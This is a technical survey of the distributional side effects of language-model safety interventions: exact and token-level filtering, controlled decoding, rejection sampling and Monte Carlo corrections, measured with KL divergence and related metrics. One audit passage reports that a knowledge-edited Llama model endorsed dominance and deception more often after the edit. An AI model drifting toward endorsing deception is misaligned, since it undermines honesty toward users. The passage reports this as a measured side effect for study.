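# Distributional Side Effects of Safety Interventions on Language Model Outputs

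## Output distributions and how changes in them are measured

A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Safety interventions aim to make harmful answers, such as working instructions for a poison, less likely. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when harmful answers become less likely, some other answers must become more likely. The distributional side effects of a safety intervention are the changes it causes among harmless answers, some of which may become more likely, become less likely or disappear.

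The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 3, Meta's openly released family of models, has 128,256 tokens. Given a prompt and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, stopping when it picks a special token that marks the end. It can sample, picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, or use greedy decoding, always picking the most probable token. Many systems sample from a shortened list, such as the most probable tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability.

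Since every step has a probability, so does every complete answer:

p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × p(end | prompt, all tokens)

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) define a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. The model's output distribution is this distribution conditioned on a given prompt, and a single response is one draw from it. When a company serves the same prompt to a million people, the responses together approximate the whole distribution, so the shares of different topics, styles, views and refusals matter.

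### Where interventions act and what they change

Developers can intervene in four places. They can filter finished answers, using a classifier to score each one and then blocking, redrawing or rewriting those that look too risky. They can steer tokens by changing the next-token probabilities during generation while leaving the model's weights (its learned parameters) alone. They can steer activations, the internal numerical states from which the model computes those probabilities. Or they can train the model further so that its new weights give harmful answers less probability. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that any intervention changes the output and so can damage helpfulness, coherence or style, which a safety score doesn't measure. They use the term "unnecessary intervention" for a change to an answer that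 would have been safe anyway.

The natural point of comparison is the model just before the intervention. Many papers call this the "base model", but the term's meaning varies. Einbinder and colleagues use it for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are already assistants, while Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use it for models trained only to predict text.

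An invented example shows how much a harm rate can hide. Suppose a prompt asks for a short story set in a laboratory. The unmodified model writes a mystery 45 percent of the time, a romance 27 percent and a comedy 18 percent. In the remaining 10 percent the story contains a usable recipe for a toxin. Three modified models never produce the recipe:

| Model | Unsafe | Mystery | Romance | Comedy | KL(modified‖unmodified) | Total variation | Effective number of kinds |
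|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 10% | 45% | 27% | 18% | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe stories removed | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Safe stories reweighted | 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Variety lost | 0% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.5 |

All three models get the same perfect score on a harm benchmark. In the model with unsafe stories removed, the safe ones keep their old proportions, as they would under exact filtering (sampling from the unmodified model's distribution restricted to safe outputs and rescaled). The reweighted model is just as varied, but it has shifted from mysteries to comedies. The model that lost its variety writes almost only mysteries. Lost variety is also a form of reweighting, but it deserves a separate name because only some measures detect it and because it can happen within a category, such as when every mystery ends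 up with the same detective and culprit.

### Distances between distributions

The commonest measure of fidelity, the closeness of the modified model's outputs to the unmodified model's, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Write p for the unmodified distribution and q for the modified one. Then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

with the sum running over all possible answers y. In words: draw answers from the modified model, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each is under q than under p, and average. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

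The order of the two distributions matters a great deal. KL(q‖p) grows when the modified model produces things the unmodified model almost never produced, but it increases much less when the modified model omits things. If an intervention keeps a set of answers that held a share m of the probability and rescales them, each remaining answer becomes 1/m times as likely and the divergence is log(1/m). Removing the unsafe tenth of the stories therefore gives a divergence of log(1/0.9), about 0.11. Removing outputs that held half the probability gives only 0.69, whether they were gibberish or every answer on one side of a political dispute. KL(p‖q) becomes infinite as soon as the modified model rules out anything the unmodified model could produce, as a perfect safety filter would.

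In *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) chose KL(q‖p) for a method of generating text because minimising it is "mode-seeking", meaning that q concentrates where p has most of its probability. Minimising KL(p‖q) is "mean-seeking", so q spreads out to cover everything, including p's unreliable long tail. KL(q‖p) is a sensible choice for producing good text, but it is less suited to showing which answers have gone missing. It is also the usual penalty for keeping a model near its starting point during preference training (training on judgements of which answers are better).

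The sum that defines KL divergence can't be computed exactly because it covers infinitely many strings. The standard method samples answers from q and averages their log ratios. Amini and colleagues show that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and that it can be negative even though the true KL divergence never is. At each position, their estimator replaces the sampled token's log ratio with the exact average over the whole vocabulary. This keeps the same expected value and never increases the variance.

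Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of |p(y) − q(y)| over all answers y, and it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. In the example, a value of 0.10 means that no yes-or-no property of the stories has become more than ten percentage points more or less common. The distance is the same whichever model comes first, and it lies between 0 and 1. It is insensitive to rare outputs, so a topic with a probability of 0.001 can vanish while total variation changes by only 0.001. It is too sensitive on long answers, where small differences at each token accumulate and push it towards 1 for models that a reader could hardly tell apart.

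When computed over whole answers, KL divergence and total variation also count every change in wording as a change in the answer. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A model may shift probability from one sentence to the other without changing the advice a patient receives.

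### Variety, meaning and categories

Entropy, the average of −log p(y), measures how unpredictable a single model's output is. Its exponential is the number of equally likely options that would be just as unpredictable, which the last column of the table gives for the kinds of story. Yang and colleagues divide the entropy of a whole answer by its length in tokens, then take the exponential. They call the result the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at a typical step. In their measurements, assistant and preference training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

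Entropy does not measure which answers a model is more likely to give. The filtered and the reweighted storytellers both score 2.8. Entropy also rises with trivial variation in phrasing and is highest for random characters. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) tries to avoid both problems. Its method places a model's answers one after another in the context of a separate pretrained model and measures how unpredictable the last answer remains given the earlier ones. It multiplies the result by a coherence term so that noise does not count as variety. On human-written sets of responses with high or low diversity, the score classified 84.6 percent correctly in its best setting, against 89.7 percent for a measure based on sentence embeddings. The coherence term sometimes failed to prevent noise from scoring higher. With one scoring model, scrambled text in a few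 templates scored 0.29, while coherent text of several kinds scored 0.19.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Einbinder and colleagues embed the steered answer and the unmodified model's answer to the same prompt, and measure fidelity as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This measure works well with paraphrase, but it reduces each pair of answers to one number, which reflects only what the embedding model encodes. Rauba and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as no detectable shift in meaning under the chosen similarity function, which is a weaker claim than no shift.

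Category shares are the simplest measure. Researchers sort a few thousand answers by topic, political view or refusal, and calculate the share in each category. This is the only measure that shows directly what has changed, so it is especially important for questions about composition. But it depends on choosing the right categories beforehand and on a classifier that sorts every group's text equally well. It also misses any loss of variety within a category.

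### Why two samples from the unmodified model are needed

When outputs are sampled, a model can give different answers to the same question even if nothing about the model has changed. The common check of comparing one answer from before an intervention with one from after it is therefore almost useless on its own. A cosine similarity of 0.8 between the two answers could mean a large shift or none at all, so readers also need to know how similar two independent samples from the unmodified model are.

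Rauba and colleagues test whether a change affects a model's outputs by drawing several answers before the change and several after. They compare the similarity scores between pairs of original answers with the scores between original and changed answers, then shuffle the labels many times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4 a healthcare question with and without an instruction to act in some role. The distance was 0.22 for "doctor", which was not distinguishable from chance, and 0.32 for "comedian", which was. Without the baseline, 0.22 would have looked like an effect. Small samples can also hide real differences. When the researchers compared other models with GPT-4, only two differed significantly, probably more because the test had limited power than because the other models were similar to GPT-4.

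Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a cruder measure of similarity, the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, and compare agreement within each model with agreement between the two. With about ten samples per prompt, their test detected a median of 77.4 percent of the compressed and watermarked variants they tried. They also explain why the usual checks can miss such changes. Comparing greedy outputs tests only the likeliest token at each step, so in the story example the unmodified model, the filtered one and the one that had lost its variety would probably all produce a mystery.

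Their most useful result for safety work is that training a model on one subject can detectably change its outputs on another. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 samples of computer code, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the data (42 small updates), the test could tell the trained model from the original more than half the time. Such a change is easy to miss if the evaluation covers only the subject of the training.

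Another way to deal with randomness is to sample from both models with the same random seed, an approach that *DiFR* (2025) contrasts with tests on whole distributions. This removes much of the noise at the start of an answer. Once the models pick different tokens, however, they are continuing different texts, and the comparison becomes harder to interpret.

### An audit that puts differences into words

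A significant test result shows that two models differ, but not how. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated audit that proposes differences in plain English and then checks them. Both models answer the same bank of prompts, grouped by subject, under the same sampling settings. For each group, GPT-5 receives twenty answers from each model and writes a short statement of how the two sets differ.

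Each statement is tested on prompts that were not used to write it. A second language model receives the statement and one answer at a time, with no indication of which model produced the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other. If the statement is accurate, the scores separate the two models. This separation is measured by the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the changed one; 0.5 is chance level. A statement passes if the separation is statistically significant after a correction that holds the expected share of false discoveries to 5 percent. The whole process costs about nine cents per statement.

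The first test used deliberately introduced differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered prompts normally, and then under an instruction to reply as someone with one of 36 traits, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. In every run, at least one group of prompts on another subject produced a statement that matched the assigned trait, and on average 65 percent of those groups did. The figure was only 10 percent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model rarely expressed that trait even when told to.

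The real cases were three modifications of Llama models. Reasoning distillation trained a model on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. Knowledge editing overwrote ten facts directly in the weights. Unlearning tried to erase knowledge of Harry Potter. None of them was safety training, so the results bear on what the audit can detect and only indirectly on what safety training does. The prompts came from Persona (statements about traits and opinions), BOLD (openings of Wikipedia sentences) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the average number of statements that passed, over three runs:

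| Modification | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model stayed on topic better, and it rejected harm and favoured human oversight more often. Pope and colleagues suggest that these behaviours came from DeepSeek-R1's own training on human feedback. On prompts about narcissism, the probability of agreeing with the statements changed by only 0.04, but a description of how the answers differed (the distilled model gave step-by-step analysis where the original was blunt) distinguished the two models with an AUC of 0.90.

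After knowledge editing, a conventional yes-or-no personality test found an average change of only about 0.015 in the probability of agreement, but in free text the edited model repeatedly drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had taught the model that a man was living in Tirana, the Albanian capital, when he died. The model also endorsed dominance and deception more often. Unlearning caused mild damage, with an average AUC of 0.59, mainly on BOLD, where the model left blanks or made factual errors.

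The zero for unlearning on Persona does not rule out a small shift. The researchers estimated in planning that, with 400 judgements per statement, the first statement to pass would need an AUC of roughly 0.60, so the test could easily have missed a smaller shift. The number of statements that pass also depends on the scoring model. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 statements per prompt bank passed with the main scorer, but only 14 and 17 with two alternatives. With all three scorers, reasoning distillation was still the largest change and unlearning the smallest.

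This design may miss two kinds of change caused by safety interventions. GPT-5 is instructed to prioritize content over style and formatting, so shifts in tone may go unreported. Lost variety is also hard to confirm because the scorer receives one answer at a time. A single story can't show that a model is repeating itself unless the statement names the repeated story.

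## Filtering out unsafe outputs exactly and token by token

A simple procedure can filter outputs exactly. It draws an answer from the unmodified model, runs a safety classifier on it, and returns the answer if it passes or draws again if it fails. "Safe" here means whatever the classifier accepts, so the procedure also removes all harmless text that the classifier mistakes for harmful text.

The procedure sets a standard for fidelity even where nobody uses it, because no fully safe distribution is closer to the unmodified model in KL divergence than the one it produces. Many token-by-token methods are meant to produce the same distribution with less computation, but most produce a different one.

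### The closest fully safe distribution

Write p for the unmodified model's distribution over answers to one prompt, m for the total probability that p gives to safe answers, and g for the result of exact filtering. Then g(y) = p(y)/m for every safe answer y, and g(y) = 0 for every unsafe one. Now take any distribution q that produces only safe answers. Wherever q is above zero, p(y) equals m × g(y), so

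KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (m g(y))] = KL(q‖g) − log m

The term −log m is the same for every fully safe distribution q. The term KL(q‖g) is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals g. Exact filtering therefore gives the unique safe distribution closest to p, with a KL divergence from p of −log m. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any yes-or-no filter. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for a safety filter, one prompt at a time. It adds that the total variation distance between g and p is exactly the unsafe share, 1 − m, which is 0.01 on a prompt that the model answers safely 99 percent of the time.

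Exact filtering keeps safe answers in their old proportions, but it usually changes the mix of topics because harm is spread unevenly across them. In the earlier example of the laboratory stories, filtering left harmless content alone because the unsafe stories formed a category of their own.

Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and 1,000 answers from the unmodified model divide up like this:

| Genre | Stories | Unsafe | Safe | Share before | Share of safe output |
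|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 300 | 120 (40%) | 180 | 30% | 21.1% |
| Drama | 500 | 25 (5%) | 475 | 50% | 55.6% |
| Comedy | 200 | 0 | 200 | 20% | 23.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 145 | 855 | 100% | 100% |

The safe share m is 0.855, so the KL divergence is −ln 0.855, or 0.157 nats. Each safe crime story becomes 17 percent more likely, since 1/0.855 is 1.17, but crime's overall share falls from 30 percent to about 21 percent. A topic's new share is its old share multiplied by its own safe fraction and divided by the overall safe fraction, which for crime is 30% × 0.6/0.855. Topics that are less safe than average therefore shrink and safer ones grow, even though the filter has no rule about topics.

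Many systems replace the unsafe answer with a refusal instead of drawing again, which gives 14.5 percent refusals, 18 percent crime, 47.5 percent drama and 20 percent comedy. The safe stories keep their original probabilities, and all the probability removed from unsafe stories goes to refusals. The total variation distance from the unmodified model is 0.145 with either method, provided that model never refused this prompt. The KL divergence is far larger with refusals because they were rare or absent before. If the unmodified model gave the same refusal once in a thousand answers, the divergence would be about 0.73 nats, compared with 0.157 for drawing again.

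The result also depends on whether the answers belong to one prompt or to many. Suppose each of the 1,000 stories responds to a separate request, 300 for crime, 500 for drama and 200 for comedy, with the same unsafe rates as before. If the system redraws until each request has a safe answer, crime stays at 30 percent, because everyone who asked for a crime story gets one. If someone pools the outputs and deletes the unsafe ones, crime falls to 21.1 percent. If the system refuses whenever its first answer is unsafe, 40 percent of the people who wanted crime get nothing, while everyone who wanted comedy gets a story. If it allows up to three attempts per request, 6.4 percent of crime requests still end without a story.

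Redrawing for each request preserves the mix of genres but moves further from the original distribution in KL divergence than deleting from the pool does. With redrawing, the divergence is 0.511 nats on crime requests, 0.051 on drama and zero on comedy, which averages 0.179. With deletion, it is 0.157, counting request and answer together. By the identity above, the difference of 0.022 is the divergence between the old mix of genres and the mix that exact filtering of the pool would give. A developer who cares about the mix therefore has to specify it separately, because minimizing KL divergence alone does not best preserve it.

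Developers routinely delete responses from a pool when they build training data. Lee and colleagues generate responses to harmful and benign prompts, keep the pairs that a classifier accepts, and merge them into one fixed training dataset. They set the balance between harmful and benign prompts before filtering, so a prompt whose responses the classifier often rejects contributes fewer examples than that balance suggests. They also put an instruction to refuse in front of the harmful prompts, which raises the acceptance rate but can change the relative probabilities of the accepted responses.

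### What rejection sampling costs

Statisticians call this draw-and-check procedure rejection sampling. It needs 1/m draws on average, so the storytelling prompt needs 1.17. Since the KL divergence is −log m, the number of draws grows exponentially with the divergence. The procedure is practical for ordinary requests to a reasonably safe model, but impractical for requests where nearly every output fails. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files in the exact format that a database program requires, and only 2 of 500 outputs were valid. That constraint concerned grammar, not safety, but a safety filter with the same pass rate would also need about 250 full answers for each one kept.

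*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), an early paper on toxicity, shows that rejection sampling with a minimum acceptance rate ε raises the model's loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n on a document of n tokens. The loss is the average of −log probability over the tokens of a text, the usual measure of how well a model predicts it. With an acceptance rate of 1 percent and a document of 500 tokens, the increase is at most 0.009 nats per token, which makes the side effects look negligible. The bound is correct, but it averages a change in the whole document over hundreds of tokens, so a model that had stopped writing about some subject could easily pass a test based on loss per token.

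Kim and colleagues try to make rejection sampling affordable with a method called GUARD. It has three steps:

1. Train or prompt a second model, the proposal, so that it often produces acceptable outputs.
2. Draw an answer from the proposal.
3. Return the answer if it passes the filter, and otherwise go back to step 2.

The output always satisfies the filter, but it follows the proposal's distribution restricted to acceptable answers, which may differ from the unmodified model's. With a for the proposal, g′ for the final output and g for exact filtering as before, Kim and colleagues prove that

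KL(g‖a) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate of a)

The left side measures how far the proposal is from the target. It splits into the distortion that remains after filtering and a measure of wasted draws. Neither part can be negative, so training that shrinks the left side limits both. Because g is the first argument, the divergence also penalises omissions heavily, which discourages a proposal that repeats a few safe answers.

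GUARD's tests didn't concern safety. In one, Google's Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the word "amazing", which it does unprompted about 0.23 percent of the time. In the other, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories had to give a gloomy opening a very positive ending, which it did 0.5 percent of the time. Training the proposal raised the acceptance rate almost 180-fold on the first task and about 60-fold on the second, and the final outputs stayed close to those of exact filtering.

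Telling the model to include "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate without training, but it made the outputs much more alike, even after filtering. The average similarity between their embeddings was 0.488, against 0.365 under exact filtering and 0.372 with the trained proposal. The prompted model also tended to put the word near the start, while under exact filtering it appeared fairly evenly through the text. Filtering at the end guarantees that outputs pass, but it can't restore the variety lost through prompting. A system prompt that tells a model to be safe could have a similar effect, though Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

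Rejection sampling also delays the response, because the system can't show the user the first word until the whole answer has passed the filter. For a long answer, this delay may matter more than the extra computation, and it is a strong reason to intervene during generation instead.

### Why a token filter must look ahead

Exact filtering does have a token-by-token form. The probability that an answer begins with a certain prefix and ends up safe is the prefix's own probability times the chance that the unmodified model will finish it safely. That chance is the value function, V. Dividing the probability for a prefix with one more token by the probability for the prefix alone gives

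g(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

The rule is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the finished answer will be safe if the model picks that token, and then rescale. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues give this formula for grammars, and Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) give it for properties of meaning, such as toxicity, in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*.

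A small example shows what happens when a method replaces V with something cruder. A model gives A and B equal probability as the first token of an answer. The unmodified model ends safely 10 percent of the time after A and 90 percent of the time after B.

| Rule for the first token | Weight of A | Weight of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Exact filtering | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 10% |
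| Block only tokens with no safe continuation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Exponential tilt of strength 2 | 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 | 0.5 × e^1.8 = 3.02 | 16.8% |
| Cut-off at V = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

Blocking only the tokens that rule out a safe ending changes nothing at this step, since a safe ending is still possible after either token. If later blocking makes every answer safe, half of all answers will begin with A, compared with a tenth under exact filtering, so safe answers that begin with A will be five times too common on average. A cut-off, the rule used in Einbinder and colleagues' value-filtered decoding, makes the opposite error here. It removes A along with its safe endings, which made up a tenth of all safe answers.

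Kim and colleagues give an example closer to real text, in which a filter forbids the word "malaria". The obvious shortcut is to set that word's probability to zero whenever it might come up. The model is then just as likely as before to begin a sentence about how a proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of something, but it has to finish with some other disease. Exact filtering also makes such beginnings less likely, because they lead naturally to the forbidden word.

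Computing V exactly for a classifier that judges whole texts requires scoring every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient shortcut works in every case, assuming the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP. Their proof imagines a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that keeps only correct solutions. Checking a solution is quick. But a token-by-token model that reproduced exact filtering would write only puzzles that have a solution, so anyone could find out whether a puzzle is solvable by checking whether the model gives it any probability. That would make a class of problems believed to be hard easy to solve, contradicting the conjecture. The theorem concerns worst cases, and ordinary safety filters may well be easier to handle. Still, every practical method has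 to estimate V or do without it.

### The exponential tilt

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, estimate V with a separate scoring model and leave the language model unchanged. They start from an objective for a single token: raise the expected value, but subtract the KL divergence from the unmodified model's next-token distribution. If the strength λ says how much value counts relative to divergence, the next-token distribution q that does best is

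q(token | prefix) ∝ p(token | prefix) × exp[λ V(prefix + token)]

The same rearrangement as before shows that the objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence between q and the tilted distribution, so the tilted distribution is the unique best choice. Many papers call this distribution a Gibbs policy. At λ = 0 it is the unmodified model, and as λ grows it increasingly favours the highest-value tokens.

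In outline, the method works like this:

1. Let the unmodified model write complete responses to a set of training prompts, and score each response.
2. Train the scoring model to predict that final score from every partial version of the response. Since the same beginning can lead to different endings, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average outcome, which is V.
3. During generation, score the possible next tokens, multiply each token's probability by exp(λV), rescale and sample.

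Mudgal and colleagues offer a second way to train the scorer. For a partial response, the scorer is trained to predict the average of its own predictions one token later, weighted by the unmodified model's probabilities. Only completed responses are given a real score. This method allows training on responses from other sources.

Unlike exact filtering, the tilt never removes anything completely, because exp(λV) is always positive. In the example with A and B, if the next token determined whether the answer was safe and the tilt of strength 2 applied there as well, about 10.5 percent of the answers would still be unsafe, down from 50. As the strength increases, A's share also falls toward zero instead of the correct 10 percent. It is 16.8 percent at strength 2, 10 percent at a strength of about 2.75, and 1.8 percent at strength 5. Increasing the strength to remove more unsafe answers therefore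 eventually removes nearly all the safe answers that begin with A as well.

This second problem comes from applying the tilt to tokens. If the tilt instead multiplied the probability of each safe whole answer by exp(λ) and left unsafe answers unchanged, A's share would be 19.5 percent at strength 2 and would approach 10 percent as the strength grew, the same share as under exact filtering. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the whole-answer objective, the kind that KL-regularised preference training uses. With a perfect estimate of V, multiplying token probabilities by V instead of exp(λV) would remove the discrepancy.

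### How large the bias is under grammar and format rules

Most measurements of local methods come from research on generating valid program code or well-formed data, not from safety research. The standard technique there is locally constrained decoding, in which software checks the possible next tokens, blocks those that would make a valid output impossible, rescales the probabilities of the rest and samples from them. These measurements are useful because a parser can determine with certainty whether an output is valid, which keeps classifier error out of the measured distortion. They shouldn't be read as estimates for safety filters.

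Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, illustrate the bias with a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output must contain exactly one 1, so the valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, and each should come up a third of the time. Local blocking leaves the first digit equally likely to be 0 or 1. After a 1 there is only one way to finish, so 100 comes up half the time and the other two a quarter each. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes the same failure with 17 equally likely valid strings, and also traces it to a rule that ignores how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending.

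Each local step is the best possible one on its own. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives this by applying the KL identity to a single token. If the permitted tokens held a share Z of the probability, blocking the others gives a KL divergence of −log Z from the original distribution, and no other distribution over the permitted tokens gives a smaller one. But these divergences add up along the answer, and the sum differs between answers. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives a formula for the ratio between two valid outputs under local blocking, which is their original ratio times the product of the Z values along the second output divided by the product along the first. In the binary example, the product is 1/4 for 100 and 1/2 for the other strings, so 100 ends up twice as likely as either of them. The total KL divergence is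 1.04 nats, against 0.98 for exact filtering.

An output therefore gains probability when the software often had to override the model while generating it. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about format rules, where blocking can steer generation towards beginnings that look easy to continue and away from correct answers. This implies that local blocking in a safety filter favours text that comes close to something harmful and is diverted at the last moment.

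Whether that is a defect depends on the goal. With the prompt that asks for any story, if the model settles the genre early and the harm comes later, blocking only at the harmful point leaves crime at 30 percent instead of 21.1. If the filtering within each genre were otherwise exact, the divergence from the original model would again be 0.179 nats instead of 0.157. The text after each diversion might read strangely, but the mix of genres would stay the same.

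*The Parser Already Knows* and *AdapTrack* argue from small examples and formulas, while *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) measures the effect in real code. It compares the probability a model assigns to its own solutions with and without blocking. The worst case was the small model Gemma-2-2B on MBPP, a set of Python-style exercises, where constrained solutions were significantly less probable on 35.82 percent of the problems. The paper attributes much of this to a checker that accepted only part of the programming language TypeScript and so rejected valid code. Because this fault is different from failing to look ahead, the figure does not cleanly measure the local bias. The corresponding fault in safety filtering is a classifier that blocks too much.

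Local blocking slows generation only slightly. In Dang and colleagues' timings on requests for structured function calls, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 1.08 times as long with it as without constraints. But local blocking can leave an output incomplete, because a model can keep opening brackets, each of them permitted, until too few tokens remain to close them.

### Monte Carlo corrections

Several methods accept that local choices are biased and correct for it with extra samples. Sequential Monte Carlo runs many partial answers, called particles, side by side:

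1. Extend every particle by one token, for example with local blocking.
2. Give each particle a weight that compensates for the bias of that step. With local blocking the weight is Z, the probability that the permitted tokens held before rescaling.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so that promising beginnings multiply and poor ones die out.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete.

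In the binary example, local blocking produces 100 twice as often as 001, but 100 has a total weight of 1/4 and 001 a weight of 1/2. Frequency times weight is 1/8 for all three strings, so the bias cancels, although the cancellation is exact only with unlimited particles. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls the underlying estimate consistent but biased, meaning it converges on the right distribution as particles are added but is somewhat off for any fixed number.

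Computing Z exactly means checking the whole vocabulary at every step. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid this. Their sampler draws a token and checks only that one. If the token fails, the sampler removes it, rescales the others and draws again, until one passes. This gives exactly the distribution that full blocking would give. To estimate Z, the sampler then continues until a second token passes, without restoring the rejected ones. The estimate is

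Ẑ = (1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) / (1 + total number of rejections)

Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the rule permits only the middle two, so Z is 0.45. The sampler draws the first token and rejects it, then draws the second and accepts it. On the extra run, it draws a permitted token on the first try. The estimate is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 1), or 0.25. This is far from 0.45, but the estimates average exactly 0.45 over all possible draws, which is all that sequential Monte Carlo requires.

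The sampler typically checks two or three tokens per step. On a task with text patterns it was about 50 times as fast as checking the full vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues then compared unconstrained generation, local blocking with a single sample, and sequential Monte Carlo with five particles. All five tasks have format or validity rules, and none concerns safety. Each cell gives the average score and the seconds per example:

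| Task | Unconstrained | Local blocking | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 (0.79 s) | 0.569 (1.07 s) | 0.608 (5.33 s) |
| Structured data in JSON format | 0.683 (2.37 s) | 0.781 (3.78 s) | 0.903 (10.51 s) |
| Goals in a planning language | 0.032 (1.07 s) | 0.180 (0.77 s) | 0.528 (2.62 s) |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.150 (0.52 s) | 0.568 (0.58 s) | 0.568 (1.52 s) |
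| Text patterns | 0.570 (0.10 s) | 0.993 (0.13 s) | 0.990 (0.36 s) |

The correction helps on the first three tasks and makes no difference on the last two. For molecules and patterns, the checker permits a token only if a valid ending exists, so local blocking rarely runs into a dead end, as it can on the other tasks. Lipkin and colleagues illustrate a dead end with a rule that no word may exceed five letters and the beginning "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Z stays high until that point and then collapses. These scores measure correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the distribution has moved closer to exact filtering.

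Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues take another route, Markov chain Monte Carlo or MCMC, which improves one complete answer by repeated revision. Their version works as follows:

1. Produce a valid answer with local blocking.
2. Choose a point in it, keep everything before that point, and rewrite the rest with local blocking.
3. Compare the two versions. Divide the new version's probability under the unmodified model by the old one's, then multiply by the chance of proposing the old version from the new, divided by the chance of proposing the new from the old.
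4. If the result is 1 or more, keep the new version. If it is less, keep the new version with that probability and otherwise stay with the old one.
5. Repeat.

The comparison uses only ratios, so the safe share m cancels and need not be known. In the binary example, if every revision starts from scratch, a move from 100 to 001 always succeeds and a move from 001 to 100 succeeds half the time. This difference exactly offsets the excess of 100 among the proposals. Every intermediate answer is valid, and the chain converges to exact filtering if it runs long enough.

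On grammar tasks, ten revisions reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 2.11 to 5.07 compared with local blocking, depending on how the method chose the cutting point. Starting from scratch each time did best, which suggests that keeping parts of the old answer helped little. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used the outputs to test a database program for bugs, a task where variety helps. One hundred MCMC samples led to tests that reached 33.70 percent of the program's branches, against 28.26 percent for local blocking. The improvement requires more computation, since ten revisions mean up to ten further generations for each answer.

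Neither correction carries over directly to safety. Both rely on a check that detects beginnings with no valid completion, but almost every beginning has a safe completion, because the model could always change the subject or refuse. Z therefore stays near 1, the weights are uninformative, and unsafe answers are detected only at the end, much as in rejection sampling. Both corrections again need an estimate of V. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes earlier work that trained such estimates, called twist functions, for sequential Monte Carlo and applied them to toxic text, among other things.

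To enforce format rules, Dang and colleagues train a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model. They calculate the chance of a valid ending under the simpler model and use it as an estimate for the language model. Generation takes 3.11 to 10.2 times as long as without constraints, depending on the size of the simpler model. On database queries, the method raised accuracy from 67.2 to 69.1 percent with eight particles, but with a single particle it was less accurate than local blocking (56.2 against 59.8 percent). The calculation only works for rules that can be written as a finite-state machine, which excludes rules like "not toxic".

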